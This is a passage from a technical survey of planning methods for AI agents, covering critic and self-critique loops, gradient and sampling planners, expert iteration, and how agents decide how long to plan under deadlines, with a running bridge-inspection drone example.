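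A longer search can also amplify errors in the scores. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tracked a gradient planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. At 720 decision points, they compared the predicted distance from the current subgoal with the real distance after the robot had carried out the plan. The real distance, measured in the latent space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 after 10 gradient steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

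The planner lowers a predicted cost $C_{\text{pred}} = C_{\text{true}} - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the world model's optimism about the plan. Each step therefore follows

$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla_a C_{\text{true}} + \nabla_a \epsilon.$$

The first term improves the plan, while the second only raises the model's estimate of how good the plan is. An error that is the same for every plan has no gradient, so it is again harmless. A small error that changes quickly from one plan to the next has a large gradient, so it can change the direction of the search even if it would rarely change the ranking of a few well-separated candidates.

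Liu and colleagues also tested how often the world model identified the best of eight plans. It did so 12.0% of the time when the plans were the final results of eight separate gradient searches, about the same as the 12.5% expected by chance, and 22.0% of the time when they came from a learned proposer. Choosing once among 100 learned proposals left the robot at a distance of 20.2, closer than the gradient search got after any number of steps.

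Their planner, CriticJEPA, therefore starts from learned proposals, takes a few gradient steps with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal, and uses the world model to choose among the results. With one of the world models, success was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two, 91.3% with ten and 90.7% with twenty. The differences among the last three are small given 150 attempts each, but the results show no benefit from taking more than two steps. Across three world models, CriticJEPA with five steps succeeded 89.1% of the time, while the original gradient planner succeeded 67.6% of the time and used 26 times as much computation.

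Good initial proposals can make refinement rounds unnecessary. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives several planners the same 9,000 evaluations per decision, including one that takes the best of the initial samples without refining them. When the samples came from a network trained to produce useful stretches of movement, this planner was the best or close to it on three tasks with goals 80 steps away, succeeding 76% to 94% of the time.

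### Drafts, faults and redrafts

A language-model planner can draft a plan, receive written descriptions of its faults from critics, and write a new draft. For the bridge drone, one critic might report that the route lands with 15% battery when the minimum is 20%, and another that the third leg crosses a railway line. These messages indicate what to change, whereas a numerical score would indicate only that the plan was bad.

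The best-known form of this loop comes from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). Hard critics check correctness, for example with VAL, a program that steps through a plan and tests whether each action is allowed. Soft critics assess qualities such as style, and can be language models. A controller merges the criticisms into the next prompt. The feedback can simply reject the plan, point out one or all of its faults, or suggest a repair. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept the plan.

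Any plan the critics accept is correct by their rules, whichever model wrote it. But the loop can find only plans that the language model can write. With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, while GPT-4 without critics solved about a third. When misleading words replaced the names of the actions and objects, the loop solved only about 10%, because the model rarely wrote a plausible draft.

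A loop like this can oscillate. If the drone's planner drops two piers to save battery, a critic may flag the lost coverage, and if the planner restores them, the critic will flag battery use again. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) describes a common precaution, which is to include the task, the latest faults and a record of earlier attempts in each new prompt. The loop also stops after a fixed number of rounds.

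Newer measurements suggest that fixing a reported fault is easier than producing a plan that works. In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models solve railway puzzles by laying track so that several cars, all moving at once, reach an engine in the right order. A simulator runs each finished layout, and if the layout fails, the model sees images of the failure and can submit a new one. GPT-6.1 Terra failed on 417 first attempts. In 175 of those cases, its first revision removed the fault it had been shown, but 132 of these revised layouts failed somewhere else and only 43 worked. In one puzzle, the model changed the same piece of track in every revision, each time fixing the last failure and causing a new one.

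Li and colleagues also let the model start afresh after each failure without seeing what had gone wrong. Revisions with feedback removed the original fault 2.5 times as often as fresh attempts did. But with an equal budget of 40,000 tokens, revising with feedback solved no more puzzles than starting afresh. The simulator was still essential for identifying working layouts, and stronger models may make better use of its feedback. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% of a harder set at the first attempt and 59.5% within five, although fresh attempts would probably have produced some of that gain too.

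### When a model judges its own plans

A simple calculation shows what a judge has to be able to do. Suppose each draft is correct with probability $p$, and the judge accepts correct drafts with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. If the model keeps drafting until the judge accepts, the final plan is correct with probability

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

A sound external checker never accepts a wrong plan, so $b = 0$. If a judge accepts correct and wrong plans at the same rate ($a = b$), the success rate stays at $p$ however many rounds the loop runs. With $p = 0.4$, a judge that accepts 90% of correct plans and 30% of wrong ones raises the success rate to 67%, while one that accepts 30% of correct plans and 50% of wrong ones lowers it to 29%.

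Early language models could fall into that last group. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring puzzles when it criticised its own solutions than when it didn't, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) collects results on arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. In these results, self-correction had mixed and often negative effects, while feedback from an external or stronger source improved performance in every case listed. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost all the new systems it covers base their criticism on an external signal, such as running the code or calling a solver.

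The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Google DeepMind. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% without any external checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68% to 89.5%. On a difficult set of delivery-planning problems, Gemini improved from 18.9% to 32.8%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

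In their method, the prompt contains the exact conditions under which each action is allowed. Instead of just saying whether its plan is good, the model has to go through it one action at a time, check those conditions and write down the resulting state. VAL follows the same procedure, but the model carries it out in words. Taking a majority vote over five such checks brought Gemini close to the results it got with a perfect checker. Self-judging can therefore work when someone has written down the complete rules and the model only has to apply them, but a drone operator rarely has such rules for wind or the behaviour of birds.

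### Refining the policy before each action

Instead of refining a list of actions, an agent can refine the policy that generates them. Gao, Parr and Konidaris (2026), in *AMBI*, do this with a short burst of reinforcement learning before every action. Their agent has a learned world model, an actor (a policy network) and a critic, which is a value function $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. At each decision, it goes through these steps:

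1. Make temporary copies of the actor and the critic.
2. From the current state, use the copied actor and the world model to imagine 128 rollouts of three steps each.
3. Update the copied critic 16 times, moving $Q(s,a)$ closer to $\hat{r} + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$, the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action.
4. Update the copied actor 4 times, so that it favours actions to which the critic gives high values.
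5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been eight iterations, then act with the improved actor.

This takes 3,072 predicted steps per action. The agent can stop after any of the eight iterations and act with the current copy. At the next decision, it starts again from the stored actor and critic.

Gao and colleagues compared AMBI with TD-MPC2, a leading method. Like MPPI, TD-MPC2 samples and reweights action sequences, but it also adds a learned value at the end of each. By the end of training, AMBI scored higher on two tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or run. TD-MPC2 did better overall on four Meta-World tasks with a robot arm, with its largest lead on an assembly task.

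More iterations raised the return on the walking task, though the agent got most of the benefit from fewer than the eight it had used in training. The number of critic updates mattered most. When Gao and colleagues kept the critic fixed and updated only the actor, the result was barely better than the unrefined stored actor. This may be because, once the actor changes, the old critic's values describe a policy that the agent no longer follows.

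AMBI can fail in the same ways as other refinement methods. It may never simulate a useful action that the stored actor rarely takes. It also follows the critic's gradient, which can point the wrong way even when the critic ranks individual actions correctly, as happened in the maze experiments.

### Training the proposer on the selector's choices

All these methods discard most of their work once the agent has acted. A slower loop keeps it by training the proposer on the plans the selector chose, so the next search starts from better candidates. Researchers call this expert iteration because the search acts as an expert for the proposer to imitate.

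AlphaZero is the best-known example. Suppose its policy network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a tree search then visits them 30, 60 and 10 times. Training moves the network's output towards the visit shares, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. When a similar position comes up, the second move starts with the highest probability, so the search can use its simulations to make finer distinctions. AlphaZero also improves the selector by training its value function on the results of its self-play games.

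In continuous control, several methods train a policy to reproduce what a planner chose. AMBI instead uses its refined actors to choose the robot's actions and trains the stored actor and critic on the resulting real experience, without having them copy the refined versions.

The same idea applies to plans written in words. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that plans that have passed sound critics make better training data than plans a model has approved itself. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) trains a specialised model on plans that VAL has accepted and tests it on new cases. In its tests, feedback during planning occasionally corrected a draft that was nearly right but did not reliably help a model that was far from a solution, a weakness that training addresses directly.

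The slower loop also makes the selector's mistakes last longer. A bad choice in a single search affects one decision, but a proposer trained on many such choices will repeat them. If the checker for the bridge drone leaves out the wind, the proposer will learn to write routes that ignore it.

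## Choosing when time is short

Refining plans, searching trees and averaging several world models all take time. In most of the experiments described so far, the simulator pauses until the planner returns an action, then advances by one step. Outside a simulator, the world keeps changing while the agent plans. If a gust pushes the drone sideways at one metre per second and its planner takes three seconds, the new route starts three metres from where the drone now is. A better plan can therefore do worse than a rough one if it takes too long to compute.

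Testing in a simulator that pauses during planning can hide large differences in speed. In *CST-WM* (2026), a planner for robots that follow a moving target took between 1.4 and 267 seconds per planning step, depending on the search budget and the graphics card. This did not affect the simulated results because the simulator waited for the planner.

### How long planning takes

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm model described earlier, takes 16 seconds to plan each action on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, according to *V-JEPA 2*. The arm stands still during planning. The planner runs ten rounds of the cross-entropy method, each with 800 candidates that are only one action long. Picking up and placing an object takes up to 18 actions, so planning can add almost five minutes. With NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator as the world model, each action took four minutes even with a tenth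 as many candidates, and a full attempt took more than an hour.

Most of this time goes into the world model's predictions. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) timed several latent models on the same type of card, each with 300 candidates, 30 rounds and five-step rollouts. A model predicts one step for all 300 candidates in a single call, so a plan needs $30 \times 5 = 150$ calls. The small models took about 3 milliseconds per call, or half a second per plan, while DINO-WM took about 565 milliseconds per call, or more than a minute per plan.

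An agent can also save time by planning less often. In the setting of *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), planning once per attempt instead of after each of six actions cuts planner calls by 83%, but the agent then loses the feedback that would correct its predictions during the attempt.

### When to stop planning

An agent can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and still get a usable answer, which tends to be better the longer the algorithm has run. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the idea in 1988, and Shlomo Zilberstein's 1996 overview explained how to use such algorithms in larger systems. Several planners from earlier sections have this property. Best-of-K selection can keep the best plan scored so far, tree search has a most-visited action after every simulation, and AMBI can act with its current policy after any iteration. Sequential halving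 fits less well because it has to know its total budget in advance to divide it up. A language model stopped halfway through its reasoning may not have produced an action yet.

The more an agent has already planned, the less further planning usually helps. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a program that plays 9×9 Go with Monte Carlo tree search. Versions that ran different numbers of simulations per move played each other, with a win counting as 1. The average score was 0.31 with 16 simulations, 0.51 with 32, 0.70 with 64 and 0.78 with 96. The first 16 extra simulations added about 0.2, while the last 32 added only 0.08.

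Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald supplied a rule for when to stop in 1991. Let $v_n$ be the expected value of the plan that the agent would choose after $n$ rounds of planning, and let $c$ be the cost of the delay that one more round causes. The value of computation is

$$\text{VOC} = \mathbb{E}[v_{n+1}] - v_n - c,$$

and the agent should continue only while this is positive.

Suppose the bridge drone hovers while it plans, and each round of planning uses enough charge to photograph 0.3 piers. In strong wind, hovering takes more power and a round costs 0.6 piers:

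| Rounds | Expected piers, ignoring delay | Gain from the last round | Net piers at 0.3 per round | Net piers at 0.6 per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | – | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 7.7 | **7.1** |
| 3 | 8.7 | 0.4 | **7.8** | 6.9 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

In calm air, the third round of planning gains 0.4 piers and loses 0.3, so the drone should run it but not the fourth. In strong wind, the drone should stop after two rounds. If it runs all five, it does no better than with the route it had before planning.

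More computation helps only if it could change what the agent does next. When all the best routes begin with the same leg, the drone can set off at once and compare the rest on the way. More computation must also improve the true value of the chosen route, not just its estimated score. The top score rises with every round partly by luck, for the same reasons that cause the optimizer's curse, so a drone that measures progress by its own scores will plan for too long.

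A rule that looks only one round ahead can also stop planning too early, for example when one round rarely finishes a usable plan but two rounds usually do. The rule also requires gains and delays to be measured in the same unit. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) puts both in one "currency", whereas several other planners work within a time limit and have no way to convert between time and reward. Finally, working out the value of computation itself requires computation, which takes time while the world keeps changing.

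### Faster comparisons in Fast-JEPA

Making each comparison faster reduces the cost of planning directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-JEPA*, start from the standard CEM planner, which draws $N$ candidates in each of $I$ rounds and rolls every one out for $H$ steps. If $W$ is the computation for one world-model prediction, the total is

$$C_{\text{rollout}} = (NI + 1)\,H\,W.$$

The extra 1 is for the mean of the last round, which this version also scores.

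If the score depends only on where a plan ends, the intermediate states are unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a world model that takes the current latent and a whole sequence of actions and predicts the final latent in one call. Their planner, Fast-JEPA, needs

$$C_{\text{Fast-JEPA}} = H\,G + (H + NI)\,W,$$

where $G$ is the computation for one call to an action generator, a network that helps to build the first plan.

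| Candidates, rounds and steps | Standard rollouts | Fast-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 10, 5 | 15,005 predictions | 3,005 predictions and 5 generator calls |
| 64, 2, 5 | 645 predictions | 133 predictions and 5 generator calls |

The lower row uses Fast-JEPA's actual settings. Each step is a block of five small actions, so a plan covers 25 actions. The planner works as follows:

1. **Generate** a block of actions from the current latent, the goal latent and the previous block.
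2. **Predict** the result of all the blocks chosen so far, always starting from the latent of the real image.
3. **Repeat** from that prediction until the plan has five blocks.
4. **Refine** the plan with two rounds of CEM, drawing candidates close to it and predicting only where each one ends.
5. **Execute** the plan with the best score, including the original plan and the final mean in the comparison.

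The original plan stays in the comparison, so refinement can't give the agent a plan with a worse predicted score, though the real outcome can still be worse. The score also ignores hazards along the way because it is based only on the endpoint.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on PushT, Reacher, Cube and TwoRoom:

| Version | PushT | Reacher | Cube | TwoRoom | Average | Time per plan |
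|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fast-JEPA | 89.0% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 10.8 ms |
| Without refinement | 84.0% | 92.7% | 100% | 98.7% | 93.8% | 5.5 ms |
| Without the generated first plan | 45.0% | 77.7% | 56.0% | 94.0% | 68.2% | 5.3 ms |
| With step-by-step rollouts | – | – | – | – | 96.1% | 20.5 ms |

The first plan matters far more than the search around it. Refining the plan by search doubles the planning time but raises success by only 2.5 percentage points, and by nothing on Cube. The direct predictions cut scoring time from 11.2 to 2.3 milliseconds without lowering success, but total time only halves because generating the first plan and running the search also take time.

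### Deadlines and moving goals

To measure how much planning time hurts performance, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, DynaGoal, from the same four tasks. In its deadline tests, planning and movement count towards one time limit. In its shift tests, the goal or the surroundings change during the attempt. The target in PushT drifts and then reverses, the targets in Reacher and Cube jump to a new place, and the doorway in TwoRoom slides back and forth. While the planner works, the robot continues its old plan or repeats its last action. None of the models had extra training for these conditions.

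| Planner | Time per plan | No time limit | Deadline | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 730–768 ms | 82.4% | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| Fast-LeWM | 390–404 ms | 83.3% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| GC-IDM | 142–170 ms | 96.3% | 12.4% | 13.8% |
| INTACT Guarded A | 111–127 ms | 96.3% | 58.8% | 35.3% |
| INTACT | 25–26 ms | 95.6% | 75.3% | 56.3% |
| Fast-JEPA | 11–14 ms | 96.5% | 87.7% | 73.8% |

The two versions of INTACT use the same trained weights, but Guarded A searches more. The extra search raised the success rate by less than a percentage point without a time limit, but lowered it by almost 17 points with deadlines. Guarded A still did better under deadlines only in TwoRoom, where it succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the other version.

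On Cube, a slow planner has little time left to act. Each action takes 0.05 seconds and the deadline is 1.25 seconds, so an agent could take exactly 25 actions if planning took no time. LeWorldModel spends 0.76 seconds on its first plan, which leaves time for nine actions. It succeeded in 3.3% of attempts, compared with 65% without a deadline. Guarded A has time for 22 actions, and INTACT and Fast-JEPA have time for 24.

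But planning time explains only part of the results. INTACT and Fast-JEPA get the same number of actions on Cube, PushT and TwoRoom, but Fast-JEPA scored 10 to 19 points higher on all three. GC-IDM computes one action at a time without searching, and the table shows its total time for 25 actions. On PushT, both GC-IDM and Guarded A had time for about 23 actions, but GC-IDM succeeded in 8% of attempts and Guarded A in 55%. The deadlines leave almost no slack, so they probably also penalise planners that take a longer route to the goal.

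Another set of DynaGoal tests separates the two effects by imposing the same response delay, from 0 to 800 milliseconds, on every planner. Fast-JEPA still did better than the other planners at every delay on PushT, Reacher and TwoRoom, so speed is not its only advantage. On Reacher and Cube, success fell sharply as the delay grew. All the reported planning times are averages from one powerful graphics card, and Zhang and colleagues note that a low average does not guarantee that every plan will meet a hard deadline.

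### Acting while the planner works

An agent needs something to do when the planner hasn't finished, and the simplest solution is a default action that is always ready. Stopping is a good default for the Perseverance rover, which stops if it finds no safe path. Stopping suits other robots less well. A drone loses charge while it hovers, and a robot that controls forces instead of positions may have no way to hold still. Continuing in the same direction can be worse than stopping if there is an obstacle ahead.

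A robot can also carry out its old plan while it computes the next one. Many VLAs output a chunk, a short sequence of actions, each time they run. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) notes that robot controllers typically need a new action every 20 to 50 milliseconds, but that a VLA with 7 billion parameters took 321 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, even after it was optimised for speed. If the robot waits between chunks, its movement keeps stopping and starting.

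Simply switching to the new chunk when it is ready can cause a jerk. The old chunk may pass over an obstacle and the new one under it, and averaging them fails just as it does for routes on either side of a pillar. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with real-time chunking, which makes the new chunk continue the old one. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions, the robot has carried out five, and computing the next chunk takes as long as four actions. The 16 actions of the new chunk then fall into three groups:

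| Actions in the new chunk | Relation to the old chunk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The robot will carry out the old versions during the computation | Fixed to the old values |
| 5–11 | The old chunk also covers these moments | Pulled towards the old values, less strongly the later they come |
| 12–16 | Beyond the end of the old chunk | Generated from scratch |

The method works with diffusion and flow-matching policies without retraining them. At each denoising step, a correction moves the early actions closer to those in the old chunk. Image generators fill in the missing part of a photograph in a similar way.

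Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including striking a match and plugging in a network cable. The method raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. When they added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, the robot's work rate stayed the same with real-time chunking but fell steadily when the robot paused between chunks. Averaging old and new chunks made the arms shake so much at these delays that it triggered the robot's safety stop. Even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses, real-time chunking finished tasks sooner than the pausing method, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes.

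The new chunk still depends on an observation from before the delay, so the robot can't react to anything that happens during the computation until the next chunk. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) adds that real-time chunking can produce a narrower range of actions than the original VLA. That would matter for a selector, which needs varied candidates.

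An agent can also keep acting by running a fast module and a slow one in parallel. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested this with language models in three games: crossing a road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. Each game moves on after the agent has generated a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action. In their system, AgileThinker, one model reasons at length about a longer plan while another picks the next action shortly before each deadline. The fast model uses the latest game state and whatever the slow model has written so far, so it doesn't have to wait for a finished plan.

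When each game step allowed 32,000 tokens, a slow model alone scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AgileThinker scored 0.90. At 4,000 tokens, the slow model's score fell to 0.05 and AgileThinker's to 0.58. The fast model alone kept up with the game, but its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, while AgileThinker's dropped from 0.88 to 0.50.

Wen and colleagues confirmed the advantage with a real clock, but each step of the game lasted six minutes. Language models have become faster since then, but a robot that needs an action every 50 milliseconds has far less time. The designer must also decide how much of each step to reserve for the fast model. The best amount was about 5,000 tokens in the road game and 2,000 in the other two.

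### Learning how long to plan

A fixed amount of planning is too much in some situations and too little in others. Muppidi and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a gating policy, to choose how much to plan at each decision. They tested it on versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that advance at a fixed rate. The planner is an AlphaZero-style tree search that completes 32 simulations per frame, and the gating policy gives it one to four frames.

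If the gating policy chooses four frames, a decision runs like this:

1. The tree search starts from the current state.
2. For three frames, the search's own policy network plays without searching, which takes about two milliseconds per action.
3. The search simulates those three actions as well, so it plans for the state in which its own action will take effect.
4. On the fourth frame, the agent carries out the action that the search has chosen, and the gating policy decides again.

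The gating policy takes as input the game state, the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of the state's value. It learns by reinforcement learning from the game's rewards alone, with no separate penalty for planning time, because a delay at the wrong moment already lowers the score. Running the policy network takes a tiny fraction of the time a search takes, so deciding how long to plan adds almost no delay.

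| Game | Best fixed amount of planning | Gating policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 points | 2,370 points |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.9 | 16.5 |

The planner runs 32 simulations per frame whatever the gating policy chooses, so the gains come from timing the same computation better. Choosing the amount of thinking at random did much worse than any fixed amount. Muppidi and colleagues also tested Hex and Go with a chess clock, where the board stays the same while a player thinks but the player's time runs down. The gating policy's average score was 0.58 in Hex, compared with 0.46 for the best alternative, and 0.59 in Go, compared with 0.51.

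The gating policy learned behavior that fits the value of computation. In Pac-Man, it acts at once when a ghost is close, because delay is most dangerous then, and plans longest when the ghosts are far away. In Tetris, it acts quickly on a nearly empty board, where almost any placement will do, and plans longer on a crowded one.

The trained policies also worked when the game and the planner ran in real time on separate graphics cards. At nine frames per second, the scores stayed close to those in simulation, but on an older card at 12 frames per second, the Tetris planner missed 51% of its deadlines. The method's search also needs a perfect simulator, which a robot doesn't have.

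A language model can learn to time its own reasoning without a separate gating policy. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the games Snake and Frogger. The game continues while the model reasons, and each new state enters the model's context, so it can revise its choice before it acts. Training starts with 1,600 tokens per game step and gradually reduces that number.

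They compared this with training in a paused game and with training under a fixed cap on reasoning. The test was a round trip across the road, which none of the models had practised:

| Training | Won, 400 tokens per step | Won, 50 tokens per step | Lost by a wrong move, 50 tokens | Lost by acting too late, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused game | 49.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed cap | 97.2% | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
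| Rising time pressure | 94.6% | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The model from the paused game reasons correctly but too slowly, while the capped model acts on time but often wrongly. The third model makes both kinds of mistake, but far fewer mistakes in total. When each step allows 400 tokens, a fixed cap works just as well.

Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, which earned only 18% of the possible reward on average in tasks outside the training set. This result is compatible with its earlier success because the setups differed. Schneider and colleagues built it from their small model, trained in paused games, and allowed 50 to 400 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues used much larger models and at least 4,000 tokens. Schneider and colleagues' own method is difficult to use outside games because nobody can slow down the physical world at the start of training.

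### Plans that expire

Planning delays can affect some options more than others. A plan that depends on catching a bus is worthless once the bus has left. In *Allocating Planning Effort When Actions Expire*, Shperberg and colleagues (2019) ask how a planner should divide its time among several unfinished plans, each with its own deadline and expected planning time. The aim is to maximise the probability of finishing at least one plan in time.

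Dividing the time equally can be the worst choice. If two plans each need five more minutes of planning and both expire in six, an equal split finishes neither. Finding the best division is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) notes that dynamic programming can find the best schedule much more easily if the deadlines are known. The search then only needs to consider schedules that work on one plan at a time, in order of deadline.

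For the general case, Shperberg and colleagues proposed a simple rule, which Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, restate. The planner works next on the plan with the highest

$$\frac{\alpha}{D_i} - \frac{\log(1 - s_i)}{e_i}.$$

Here $D_i$ is the expected time until plan $i$ expires, $s_i$ is the probability of finishing it in time with $e_i$ minutes of work, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on urgency. The planner picks the $e_i$ that gives the most progress per minute, so it doesn't stop too early on plans that yield results only after several rounds.

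Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success after two minutes of work and expires in 20 minutes, while plan B has an 80% chance after five minutes and expires in six. Without the urgency term, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.32, so the planner starts with A and then has too little time for B, which leaves the planner with a 50% chance of success. With $\alpha = 1$, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.49. The planner works on B and then on A, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90\%$. The rule does badly when a deadline is very uncertain. A later version estimates how much a delay would reduce each plan's chances.

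Elboher and colleagues extend the problem to agents that can start acting before they have a complete plan. In their example, a traveller has to reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes:

| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Planning still needed | 8 minutes | 4 or 8 minutes, equally likely |
| Travel | Leaves in 6 minutes, takes 22 | 2 minutes to call, 20 to drive |
| Unknown last step | 10-minute bus ride with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing | Payment takes 1 or 10 minutes, equally likely |

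A traveller who has to finish planning before setting off will miss the train. The taxi gets there on time only if planning takes four minutes and payment takes one, so the chance of success is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$.

If planning can continue on the way, the traveller should work on the taxi plan for four minutes. With probability 0.25, this produces a taxi plan that works. Otherwise, the traveller boards the train and plans the rest on board, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The total chance of success is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 85\%$. Boarding the train without considering the taxi would give 80%, so most of the improvement comes from being able to act on an unfinished plan. The risk is that some actions can't be undone. Once the train has left, the traveller can no longer switch to the taxi, even if the plan made on board turns out to need the bus.

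## Comparison with a single end-to-end policy

An end-to-end policy needs no rollouts and has no scoring formula that could be wrong. Whether an agent gains from a separate planner and selector depends on how often its goals change, how much time it has and how good its policy already is.

### What each design offers

Suppose the bridge drone's operator raises the minimum battery at landing from 20% to 35%. In the split design, the operator changes one number in the selector, and the drone switches from route B to route C. A single end-to-end policy trained under the old limit needs retraining, unless its designers made the limit one of its inputs. A split agent can also use more computation on a hard decision than on an easy one. It can even improve a policy whose weights nobody can change, as the world model did in the Meta-World tests by choosing among a VLA's proposals.

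An end-to-end policy usually responds faster, and its training adjusts the whole network towards success at the task. In a split agent, engineers usually train the world model to predict, which may or may not help the agent choose well. A split agent also loses any information its parts don't pass on. The drone's selector receives a table of piers and battery levels, so it can't select a route for its calmer air if the table has no column for wind.

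Separate modules can also encode conflicting rules. *A Unified Approach to Model-Based Planning and Execution*, by Muscettola, Dorais and colleagues, describes this problem in Remote Agent, NASA software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for a total of two days in May 1999. One module planned, another carried out the plans, and a third estimated the spacecraft's condition and worked out how to recover from faults. Each had its own modelling language, and the same requirement often appeared in several of them in different forms. Engineers had trouble tracking the discrepancies, which raised costs and made the software less reliable. If the drone's selector accepted routes that land with 20% battery but its flight controller turned for home at 25%, the drone would abandon routes that the selector had approved.

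The separation also let the NASA team build most of the modules from existing technology and tune each one to its job. The planner took one to four hours to produce a plan, while the module that ran it had to react to events within four seconds. As a remedy, Muscettola and colleagues propose a single model of the spacecraft and its rules for all the modules to share, not a learned policy. Their argument is therefore against writing the same rule several times, which a split design can avoid.

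### Why search can make a good policy worse

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding search to a policy can do considerable harm. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, states instead that adding a reasonably accurate world model to any policy does not make it worse, but leaves the proof to another manuscript.

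They begin with a case in which the world model and the value function are both perfect. An agent moves along a chain of states, where at each step one of its $A$ actions takes it forward and the others drop it into a trap with no further reward. A random sequence of $n$ actions avoids the trap with probability $1/A^n$. With ten actions and 1,000 random sequences, the coverage formula from the section on proposers gives a 63% chance that at least one sequence avoids the trap over three steps, but only about a one in ten million chance over ten steps. Better predictions can't help, because the search almost never samples the right sequence. An agent that skipped the search and took the highest-value action at each step would always avoid the trap.

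Practical systems reduce this problem by searching only a few steps ahead and using the policy to propose candidates. Chang and colleagues therefore also compared two strong learning methods with similar networks. MR.Q learns to predict states and rewards, but only to obtain useful internal features, and a policy network chooses its actions. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead.

Researchers tested TD-MPC2 with and without its search, and added the same search to MR.Q. On 17 tasks with simulated bodies, search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 but raised TD-MPC2's on 12. MR.Q predicted states more accurately on 13 of the 17, so poor predictions can't explain the difference.

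Chang and colleagues trace the harm to the value function. Both methods train it by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the policy network would take in the next state. When the policy network controls the agent, the agent soon tries that action, and the result corrects an estimate that was too high. When a search controls the agent, it often picks something else. The agent then gets little experience of $\pi(s')$, so the inflated estimate survives and spreads to earlier states through the update. The search also uses these estimates to score the ends of its rollouts, which draws it towards the states that the value function overrates.

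The measurements fit this account. Adding search to MR.Q produced overestimates in nearly every environment. Search helped only in Ant, a task with a four-legged body, where the overestimate was smallest. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but its estimates were still far too high on the tasks where it did better without search.

One solution would be to run a search for $\pi(s')$ during training, so that the value function describes the agent that acts, but this would take 256 searches per update with the default settings. Other methods train the policy to imitate the search. Chang and colleagues found that the search's choices change much faster during training than the policy's do, which makes them an unstable target.

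Their own method, MRS.Q, keeps ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate:

$$r + \gamma \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,10\}} Q_i(s', \pi(s')).$$

When MRS.Q searches, it takes the same minimum at the end of each rollout. Suppose the ten functions give a familiar final state values between 6.8 and 7.2, and an unfamiliar one values between 4 and 10. Both averages could be 7, but the familiar state has the higher minimum, 6.8 compared with 4. MRS.Q also keeps the three-step horizon and drops the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions, because the search already varies them enough. Two smaller changes stabilise the predicted latents and give more weight to predicting when an episode ends.

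The table gives average scores after a million steps of training. Gym scores are relative to an older method, and the others are in thousands of points:

| Benchmark | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search | TD-MPC2 | MRS.Q |
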